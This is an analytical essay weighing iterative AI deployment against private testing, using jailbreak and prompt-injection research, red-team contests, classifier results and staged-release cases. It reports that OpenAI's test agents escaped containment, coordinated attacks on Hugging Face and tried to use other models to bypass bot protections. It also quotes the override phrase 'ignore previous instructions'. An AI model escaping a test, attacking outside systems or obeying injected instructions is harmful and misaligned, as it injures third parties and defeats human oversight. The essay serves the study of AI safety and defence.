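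OpenAI changed one safeguard because of what it learned from use. Propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the texts its models could produce. It then ran a pilot with longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts which spread or promote misleading material might be the greater danger. Without the pilot, OpenAI might have kept the old limit for a long time, even though it inconvenienced honest customers.

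OpenAI also found that academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some tests used multiple-choice questions, although its customers wanted the model to write text. Others measured a single narrow bias or grouped everything together as "toxicity". OpenAI used what it had learned to build its own tests and filters.

This is good evidence that developers learn from real use, but the examples come from OpenAI, which gave no breakdown of the cases. Spam for dubious remedies is also much older than language models, so a more varied group of testers might have thought of it. OpenAI could count only the misuse it had noticed, and in the same text it asked what kinds of incident it might be missing.

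The lessons from GPT-3 also came from a much more cautious release than ChatGPT's. OpenAI started with a private trial, reviewed customers' plans and limited how much they could use the models. It ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. It said it wanted to learn as much as possible "at small scale" before larger launches. ChatGPT, by contrast, had a million users within five days. The misuse of GPT-3 therefore supports letting some outsiders use a system, but it does not show that a company should open it to everybody.

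The history of prompt injection supports both sides. Goodside could demonstrate the problem because OpenAI had made GPT-3 available, but Greshake and colleagues developed many of the later attacks using mock-ups. Both efforts required access to a model but not millions of users.

Public use is better at revealing mistakes that users notice than at revealing the most damaging attacks. In 2023 OpenAI said that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. Someone who gets a wrong answer has good reason to report it. Someone who finds a jailbreak for fun may boast about it online, where the developer can read about it. But a thief who finds a way into other people's mailboxes will keep quiet, and the victims may not know what happened.

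### Who benefits when a flaw becomes known

The public learns about a system's flaws along with the developer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, addresses a similar problem, asking whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. People who work on computer security often favour disclosing flaws, because the software's maker can then write a patch and send it to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that disclosure will work the same way in their field.

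On their account, disclosure helps defenders most when a good fix is possible, someone has the resources to develop it, and it can reach the people at risk quickly. Disclosure does less damage when attackers already have the knowledge or can't use it. Software flaws often meet these conditions. The conditions are harder to meet when the weakness lies in how people and institutions behave, as when a bank's customers trust a familiar voice that a machine can now imitate.

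These conditions were proposed for scientific papers, but they apply well to flaws that public use exposes. The redis-py bug met all of them. Jailbreaks meet them only partly, because users learn from each success which kinds of trick are worth varying once the developer has blocked the known one.

The argument for learning from public use is weakest for prompt injection, which has no complete fix. Defences have improved since 2022, but the most dependable one is still to limit what an assistant can access. Willison recommended much the same before ChatGPT was released, so developers did not need millions of users to learn it.

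The ability to fix flaws quickly helps little if nobody acts on reports of them. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the serious incidents of that summer because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. In the full report, carried by DT Next, the employees said that no new precautions followed.

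In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems with help from one of Anthropic's models. One of Hacktron's researchers said the attack could have given him full access to employees' internal messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

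In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw in ChatGPT. An attacker who had already compromised a user's device could exploit it to read all of that user's chats and secretly interact with the user's browser. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said the report made no progress in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw.

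OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes all such reports seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws the outside researchers found, though it recognised "a need to move faster". The employees were anonymous, but reporters had seen some of the messages. The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to read its account with some care. Two badly handled reports also can't show how the company usually handles them.

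Even so, these examples weaken the argument. The flaws that Hacktron and Objective-See found were in ordinary software, where repairs are quickest and disclosure should help defenders most. If a report about such a flaw can go unaddressed until someone calls a friend, OpenAI cannot assume that wider use will automatically make its systems safer. In 2022 OpenAI also admitted that it had dealt with misuse more slowly when it had no clear policy on the subject.

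### Release now or in six months

Even if a developer handles every report well and learns three times as fast in public as in private, that doesn't necessarily mean it should release its system immediately. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

A new chatbot has 100 flaws. While the developer works in private, it removes them at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a month. Once the public uses the chatbot, the rate rises to 30 per cent. Each remaining flaw causes one unit of harm for every month of public use and none before release. If the developer waits T months, the total harm is

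(100/0.3) × e^(−0.1T)

If 100 flaws each last an average of three and a third months in public, immediate release causes 333 units of harm. After six months of private work, about 55 of the flaws remain, so releasing then causes about 55 percent of that harm, or 183 units.

Under these assumptions, private repair is slow but harms nobody, while every public repair comes after some harm. Doubling the speed of public learning halves the harm for both release dates, so waiting remains just as attractive. The table shows what happens when other assumptions also change.

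| Assumption | Harm if released now | Harm if released after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 333 | 183 |
| Public repair at 60% a month | 167 | 91 |
| 40 of the flaws can be found only in public | 333 | 243 |
| Harm per flaw grows 15% a month until release | 333 | 450 |
| Harm per flaw grows 15% a month after release | 667 | 366 |

If OpenAI is fully right about the limits of laboratories, as in the case with 40 hidden flaws, private work never finds those flaws. They cause 133 units of harm no matter when the release takes place, but waiting still reduces the harm from the other 60 flaws.

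Faster learning alone, then, can't justify an early release, but benefits to users or lessons for later systems could. Waiting prevents about 150 units of harm over six months, so an immediate release is better if users would gain more than the equivalent of 25 units a month. Each flaw present at release causes three and a third units of harm, so an early release would also make up for the harm it causes if it taught the developer enough to remove about 45 more flaws from later systems before their release. OpenAI promises such lessons from iterative deployment, but cautions in the same text that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

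The harm from each flaw may also grow while the developer waits. If it grows by 15 per cent a month until release, waiting six months causes 450 units of harm instead of 333. In general, waiting does more harm than good when the harm from each flaw grows faster than private work removes flaws. This could happen if a company keeps adding abilities to an unreleased system, so that it is much more powerful when the public first encounters it. OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt makes most sense in this situation.

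How much harm waiting prevents depends heavily on what makes the stakes grow. If the release itself causes the growth, waiting again prevents a lot of harm, as the last line of the table shows. ChatGPT's release had this effect when OpenAI soon added plugins. A developer can also slow the growth after release by adding fewer functions, which reduces the harm whatever the release date.

### Whether failures stay small

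OpenAI's preference for gradual release assumes that progress is gradual too. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, and the developer has time to correct them.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first author of its 2022 text, criticised the 2025 text soon after it appeared. In it, OpenAI described its reluctance to release an earlier model, GPT-2, as part of an outlook it had since abandoned. Brundage replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was an early example of iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. The model later turned out to be fairly harmless, but he argued that this didn't show caution had been wrong given what people knew at the time.

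His more important objection was about the burden of proof. He thought the text treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would keep releasing products. He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

The objection is a particular problem for iterative deployment. According to OpenAI, much of the evidence about a system's dangers comes from using it in the real world. If critics have to produce that evidence before a release, they can't, so the release goes ahead and the harm has begun by the time the evidence exists.

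OpenAI could answer that it doesn't demand such proof. It writes that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it may restrict a system to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable despite the benefits. That is a fair answer to the charge that it would release anything. But someone still has to decide when a risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI refers to a separate company framework for the hard choices. Brundage is concerned about what the company does when the evidence is unclear.

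David Robinson went further in October 2026, just after resigning from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had helped write that framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that iterative deployment is trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

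Robinson argued that a developer can learn from every failure and still do more damage over time. If failures become half as common with each new generation of systems but three times as harmful, the expected harm per generation rises by half. Eventually one failure may be too large to recover from. He had in mind an irreversible loss of control over AI, which he thought would be much worse than a nuclear meltdown.

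He wanted AI companies to learn from people who run nuclear power plants and airports, and to develop new ways to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time". Defenders of early release could reply that those industries also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people.

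The reply is historically right, but it doesn't help OpenAI much. People who know how earlier industries learned have less excuse for repeating the process, and Robinson's comparison is with those industries as they work now. They expect people to make mistakes, so they use several layers of protection to keep one mistake from causing a disaster. A chatbot maker can do the same even though it can't make the model perfect, for example by not letting an assistant that reads emails from strangers send any emails.

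OpenAI agrees with the principle. In 2025 it wrote that it drew on aerospace and nuclear power in "layering" its defences, so that all of them would have to fail before anything serious happened. The disagreement is mainly about whether the company does what it says. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that OpenAI responded to the essay by saying it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both, pausing training of its most advanced models in September and deciding not to release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra.

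These decisions show that OpenAI does not always release first and learn later, which partly answers Brundage. They also suggest that the company no longer expects all failures to be small enough to learn from in public. That expectation still seems reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text and is a little better than the last one, but much less so for agents that can break into other people's computers.

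### The Hugging Face incident

The failure that most discredited trial and error happened before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, along with other organisations. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, hundreds of agents coordinated with one another and got into systems that run live services. Sam Altman called the incident OpenAI's "most severe". According to DT Next, an independent report released in September found that agents had also tried to message Anthropic's Claude and to use other AI models to get past a website's bot protections.

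No customer asked for the attack, so keeping OpenAI's agents off the market would not have stopped it. This is a problem for critics who treat the laboratory as the safe alternative to release. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their AI systems escaped from tests and attacked outside computers.

The incident also contradicts the numerical example's assumption that private work harms nobody. If testing harms outsiders, six more months of it may be worse than releasing the system. With the original figures, this is true if testing causes more than 25 units of harm a month. But a company can reduce this harm by containing its tests properly, and it has more control over its own tests than over what millions of users do. A company that can't contain a model in a test has little reason to think it can control the model after release.

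Robinson cited the attack as an example of what trial and error leads to. The example is fair if he meant a general habit of fixing problems after they appear, but it is weaker evidence about releasing products to the public, because the incident began in a test and the public had no part in it.

This case weakens the claim that companies must release their systems to find out what is wrong with them. Two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI did not need a public release to learn that its monitoring was poor.

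## How far defences have improved since 2022

Enough time has passed since 2022 to test OpenAI's argument against measurements. If it is right, today's chatbots should be much harder to fool, and developers should have learned most of what they know about resisting attacks from public use. Jailbreaks and prompt injection need to be assessed separately, because a defence against one may do little against the other.

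### Retraining ChatGPT

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who had made the chatbot, three months after its release. OpenAI had already updated it several times. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said the team spent the weeks after the launch going through the worst examples users had found. Many were jailbreaks, and OpenAI added them to the data it used to train and test later models. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and users had reported others quietly.

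Iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of learning, but OpenAI also used adversarial training. In this method, one chatbot writes attacks on another, and the developers add the successful ones to the second chatbot's training data, hoping it will learn to ignore them. A company can do this before anyone outside has access to the system.

The public mostly supplied more examples of a known problem. OpenAI's staff and outside testers had tried to break ChatGPT before the launch. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, told Heaven that OpenAI had known jailbreaking was possible. He expected retraining to make jailbreaking a lot more difficult but was unsure whether it would ever go away. None of the four gave a figure for the improvement so far, and Agarwal said it was still quite easy to write prompts that got round ChatGPT's refusals.

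In May 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fortune that the way companies learned from their users was "kind of a scattershot approach". She said that when someone's discovery went viral, the company might fix the problem if it was egregious enough or if the person who found it was influential.

### The DEF CON exercise

Chowdhury helped to organise a more systematic test, the DEF CON contest of August 2023. Each participant had 50 minutes to attack the eight models and could choose from 21 challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge* presents the organisers' data, which cover 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702 as successful.

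Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gave a success rate of 15.5 per cent, which is the number of accepted submissions divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of submissions instead gives 42 per cent. (The organisers' summary gives 45.39 per cent, which does not match its own totals.) Neither figure is the chance that an attack works, because the lower one counts every abandoned conversation as a failure and the higher one leaves out attempts that participants did not think worth submitting.

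Many of the challenges also had little to do with security. According to ITPro Today, judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions that showed a model making arithmetic mistakes, but only 20 per cent of those that tried to make one excuse human rights violations. But more than half the submissions succeeded on two tasks closer to security: extracting a hidden credit card number and obtaining administrator rights on a fictional company's network.

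Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, the best-known trick of 2022, failed in all 580 attempts, which suggests that developers had learned from earlier attacks. The approaches that worked best looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story, so they were hard to filter.

The exercise could not show which companies had improved, partly because the models were anonymous. Some had little safety training while others had extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". The companies promised to use the data to make their systems safer. The public report appeared on 3 April 2024, almost eight months after the event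 and about two months later than planned.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented improvement against jailbreaks came from Anthropic in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to Claude, which are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. One checks the user's request and the other checks the answer.

The researchers started with a list of plain-language rules, which they called a constitution. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category in the constitution. The researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the results. The second classifier checks Claude's answer as Claude writes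 it and stops the answer if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. People attacked an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product.

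The second version was practical, but the researchers tested it only against prepared attacks. It cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. These are good results, though people who adapt their attacks may succeed more often.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately and so could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless by itself. The replacement reads the answer together with the request. To save money, the final system first uses a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harm in the numbers the chatbot computes while it writes. It runs a full classifier only when the probe flags a possible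 problem, which happened in about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

The table compares the versions that paid red-teamers attacked. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
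| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check added | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the last figure depends on a single flaw. If the final system had been no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a roughly 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The models attacked, the bounties and the questions also changed between rounds.

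Some attackers have done better than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version whose first check uses little compute. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

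Even a successful jailbreak may make a model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions through two attacks of the kind that defeated the earlier design, it scored 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

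The tests also cover a narrow field, because these classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and were not designed to stop other misuse, such as writing fraudulent invoices.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which makes companies easier to compare. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get the older one to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Once found, the attacks worked almost equally well, on 98 per cent of requests for the older system and 89 per cent for the newer one.

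Seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone who is merely curious, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. A state intelligence service could easily spend that much time. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The improvement is also limited to some systems and requests. Xander Davies of AISI said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but ten minutes to get other harmful content. He said the time also varied by provider, from about half an hour to five hours. Open-weight models, whose users can switch off any added classifier, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

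Results from 2026 suggest that some companies have since strengthened their guardrails against cyberattacks too, though AISI still gets past them. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI chose for testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its guardrails, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version held. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's safety report on the next model, GPT-5.6, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

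*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below $14,000. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because $14,000 would pay for many hours of expert work and OpenAI had blocked AISI's attacks before the release. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Since attackers can choose the weakest model, the best guardrails protect the public less than their test results suggest.

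### Prompt injection

Defences like Anthropic's depend on knowing which subjects are dangerous, but that knowledge helps much less against prompt injection. "Forward this message to Ben" is an ordinary request if the user types it and an attack if a stranger has hidden it in an email. A classifier would have to determine who gave the instruction and whether the user would want the assistant to follow it, and the words alone may not reveal either.

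Researchers have tried many other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites a small model trained to detect injections, a method of training models for a single task, and the "sandwich defence", in which the developer puts instructions before and after the untrusted text. Its main finding is that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

An adaptive attacker knows what the defence is and changes the attack until it works. Researchers usually test a new defence against a fixed collection of old attacks instead. A developer whose defence blocks them all still doesn't know how it would do against someone who has studied it. Real attackers have a reason to study a defence that protects millions of mailboxes, so a low attack success rate on a fixed collection is weak evidence of security.

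Competitions can bring in attackers who adapt their methods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest on an online platform run by the company Gray Swan, where people from around the world attacked AI agents for cash prizes totalling $171,800. AISI was the main sponsor and reviewed disputed results by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors.

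In one successful attack, a user got a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. The researchers call this prompt injection, but under the definitions used here it is a jailbreak, because the attacker was the user. It is still relevant to assistants that read strangers' text, because it shows how much an attack can achieve when a model has access to other people's data. If the clinic's software opened only the logged-in patient's record, the attack would fail even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

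That repair limits what the model can reach, as the NCSC recommends, and it works equally well against old and new attacks. Improvements to the model itself are less reliable, and the NCSC doubts that they will ever eliminate prompt injection.

### Why a 1 per cent success rate can be unsafe

If a developer cuts to 1 per cent the chance that a planted instruction works, the assistant may be safe as long as attacks are rare. But an attacker who sends the instruction to a thousand of its users can expect to succeed with about ten of them.

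An attacker who wants to get into a particular person's mailbox can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 99.996 per cent chance of including at least one success. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 1 in 100,000.

The attempts may not be independent, but that doesn't necessarily help the victim. Perhaps one planted text in 100 always works and the rest never do. The attacker can open an account with the same assistant, test different texts on it privately, and send the victim only the one that works.

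One planted instruction may be enough to steal someone's emails, but a person jailbreaking a chatbot for a long technical project may need to succeed many times, and so may face much worse odds at the same success rate per attempt. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of several steps, in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the project has ten steps and all of them need detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The model is deliberately simple, and an attacker who can retry a failed step will do better, but a guardrail that often fails can still prevent a complicated crime.

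The figure of one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts measures how hard the flaw was to find, but anyone who finds it can use it repeatedly until Anthropic notices and repairs it.

### What caused the gains

Developers need a public release to learn from ordinary users, but they can invite red-teamers, pay bounties and do laboratory research without one. So the improvement in defences against jailbreaks supports the case for early release only to the extent that it came from public use.

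Anthropic developed its classifiers mainly in the laboratory. A language model wrote the harmful and harmless examples, and another automated process generated attacks. Contractors supplied the ordinary conversations that the classifiers were trained not to flag, because Sharma and colleagues did not use customers' data for this. Paid red-teamers then tested the prototype and found a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had detected harm. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the whole programme, very little for a large AI company.

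Public use still contributed, because the automated attacks imitated known jailbreaking techniques, including some that had spread among chatbot users. Anthropic also set the classifiers' thresholds partly with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT's models, and checked the refusal rate on its own customers' conversations. Without real users, it would have been hard to tell whether a guardrail annoyed one person in a thousand or one in ten. In this case the company seems to have learned more from public use about honest customers than about attackers.

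The DEF CON exercise shows the value of having many people test a model. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop there that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". A company does need outsiders for that, but those at DEF CON worked on laptops in a conference room and could have attacked unreleased models in the same way.

AISI's measurements cast doubt on the idea that public exposure makes systems secure. The older of its two systems came out at least a year after ChatGPT, yet an expert broke it in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Users had already found the problem, but it had not been fixed. AISI credits the later improvement to safety training, extra monitoring and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering and found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its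 resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation).

The pattern of the gains supports the same conclusion. Companies made the most progress on biological misuse, which very few of their users ask about, and much less on other harmful content, which people have been getting chatbots to produce for fun since 2022. The comparison is imperfect because biological misuse may be easier to guard against. AISI notes that a company can more easily block a category of requests that has few legitimate uses. But FAR.AI's leaderboard shows a similarly wide spread between four models that were all in public use.

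Defenders of early release can reply that its main benefits were indirect. Thousands of people learned to attack chatbots by experimenting with ChatGPT and its rivals, and companies now hire some of them as red-teamers. Embarrassing jailbreaks may also have persuaded executives to pay for better guardrails. Both effects are plausible but nearly impossible to measure. They would support the early release of the first public chatbot more than that of later ones, because once hackers can practise on one company's product, another company can invite them to test its own before release.

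### Whether ordinary software improves with age

Defenders of early release also point to ordinary software, which companies have for decades released with flaws and patched later. In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter asked whether software security improves with age, like wine, or spoils, like milk. Their study covered 15 versions and seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security.

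When the study ended, 61 per cent of OpenBSD's lines of code had not changed since the study began, and 62 per cent of the flaws reported during the study had been there from the start. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws were declining, which suggests that fewer remained to be found. So years of exposure and repair did slowly make this system safer.

Other software may not improve so reliably. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear evidence that finding and patching flaws makes software much better. His data were consistent with people finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. But a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found that OpenBSD became more secure over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine. It also found that today's developers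 do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Old software improves because a repaired line normally stays repaired and most of the code around it doesn't change. A chatbot's guardrails are less stable because developers keep replacing the model. But developers can keep their collections of past attacks, their tests and their separate classifiers, and can improve these from one model to the next, as Anthropic did.

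Additions to ordinary software bring new flaws too. The newer 39 per cent of OpenBSD's code accounted for 38 per cent of the reported flaws, although people had had less time to search it. Access to email or a web browser is a similar addition to a chatbot. Developers who have studied years of jailbreaks typed into the chat window still know little about what a stranger's email can make the new version do.

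## Options between full release and no release

Most launches fall between opening a system to everyone and keeping it in the laboratory, though people often argue about early release as if these were the only choices. Microsoft began Bing's chatbot with a waiting list, and OpenAI gave its plugins to a small group first. A developer can restrict who uses a system, which model they get, what the model can do, and how fast the number of users grows. A staged release differs from a slow launch because the developer checks the system before each step in loosening these restrictions.

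### What each restriction protects against

| What the developer restricts | Weakness this reduces most | What outsiders can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Jailbreaks and misuse | Whatever invited users and testers notice |
| Which model | Misuse that needs the strongest model | Flaws that the weaker model shares with the stronger one |
| Which functions | Prompt injection | Flaws in the remaining functions |
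| How fast use grows | Ordinary software faults | Common flaws quickly, rare ones slowly |

Vetting users does little to prevent prompt injection, because the attacker isn't a user. Even if Ana passed a background check, Ben's white text would still get into her summary. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would protect her much better.

Slow growth limits the number of people a flaw can hurt before the developer repairs it. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 10,000 each month, the developer notices it after three reports, and the repair takes another month. With a million users, the three reports arrive within a day, but the flaw harms about 100 more people during the repair, for a total of about 103. With 30,000 users, the reports take a month to arrive, but the flaw harms only three more people during the repair, for a total of six.

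Releasing a system to a small group first reveals flaws only if the people harmed notice the harm and report it. It is also poor at revealing rare flaws. If a flaw harms one user in ten million each month, a group of 30,000 would have about one case every 28 years, so the developer will probably discover the flaw only after a wider launch.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used those nine months.

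Anyone could download the released versions of GPT-2, and OpenAI could not see what people did with them, so it monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, so their evidence is mainly about amateurs.

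OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news articles hand-picked from the model's output. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75 per cent of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that releasing the largest version would add less risk than the previous release had.

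In May, OpenAI published samples of text from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding. This let outsiders start building defences against a model they could not yet use. Detectors trained on a small version's text were worse at recognising a larger version's, but those trained on the largest version's text also worked well on the smaller ones. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest version's text with about 95 per cent accuracy, but most of its flags would be wrong if machine-written text were rare. If one message in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies about 5 per cent of both human and machine text, people wrote about five of every six messages it flags.

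Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently reproduced GPT-2 before the staged release was over. The Munich student decided not to publish his version, but the Brown group published theirs. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would not stop a motivated person from reproducing the model. They also found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing text from GPT-2 without a lot of human supervision, so it is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm.

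Releasing the smaller model first may protect people less than it once did. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in a large version called Astra and a lighter one called Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 per cent, so releasing Sol alone would have withheld very little of this ability.

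### Microsoft postpones Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen so users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to launch it on a new line of computers on 18 June. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers ran early versions and found that Recall stored the text from the snapshots in an unencrypted database that malicious software on the computer could have read.

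In early June Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt the data and make users confirm their identity before searching it. A few days later it withdrew Recall from the June launch and decided to give it first to volunteers who test Windows. They got it in November, and the general release began in April 2025.

The flaw in Recall was an ordinary security problem with a well-understood repair, so Microsoft knew what it had to fix before release. It could also sell the computers without Recall, so the delay cost it less. Researchers found the flaw before any customer had bought one of the new machines, so outside scrutiny did not require a public launch. The case is less informative about prompt injection, which has no well-understood repair.

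### Giving defenders the strongest tools first

AI that can find software flaws can help owners repair them or intruders exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers everywhere have similar tools. Anthropic had begun acting on the same idea in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else.

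How much early access helps depends on patching flaws as well as finding them. If defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers would later find, and 70 per cent of computers are patched in time, early access closes 56 per cent of the openings. A published patch also reveals where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. So if a developer helps people find flaws faster than anyone can distribute the patches, people who update slowly may become less safe.

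OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It had paused work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, and *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported its public release in September. Only a small group got access to its strongest cyber functions. Honest users could still benefit from the rest of the model, and OpenAI could learn from them.

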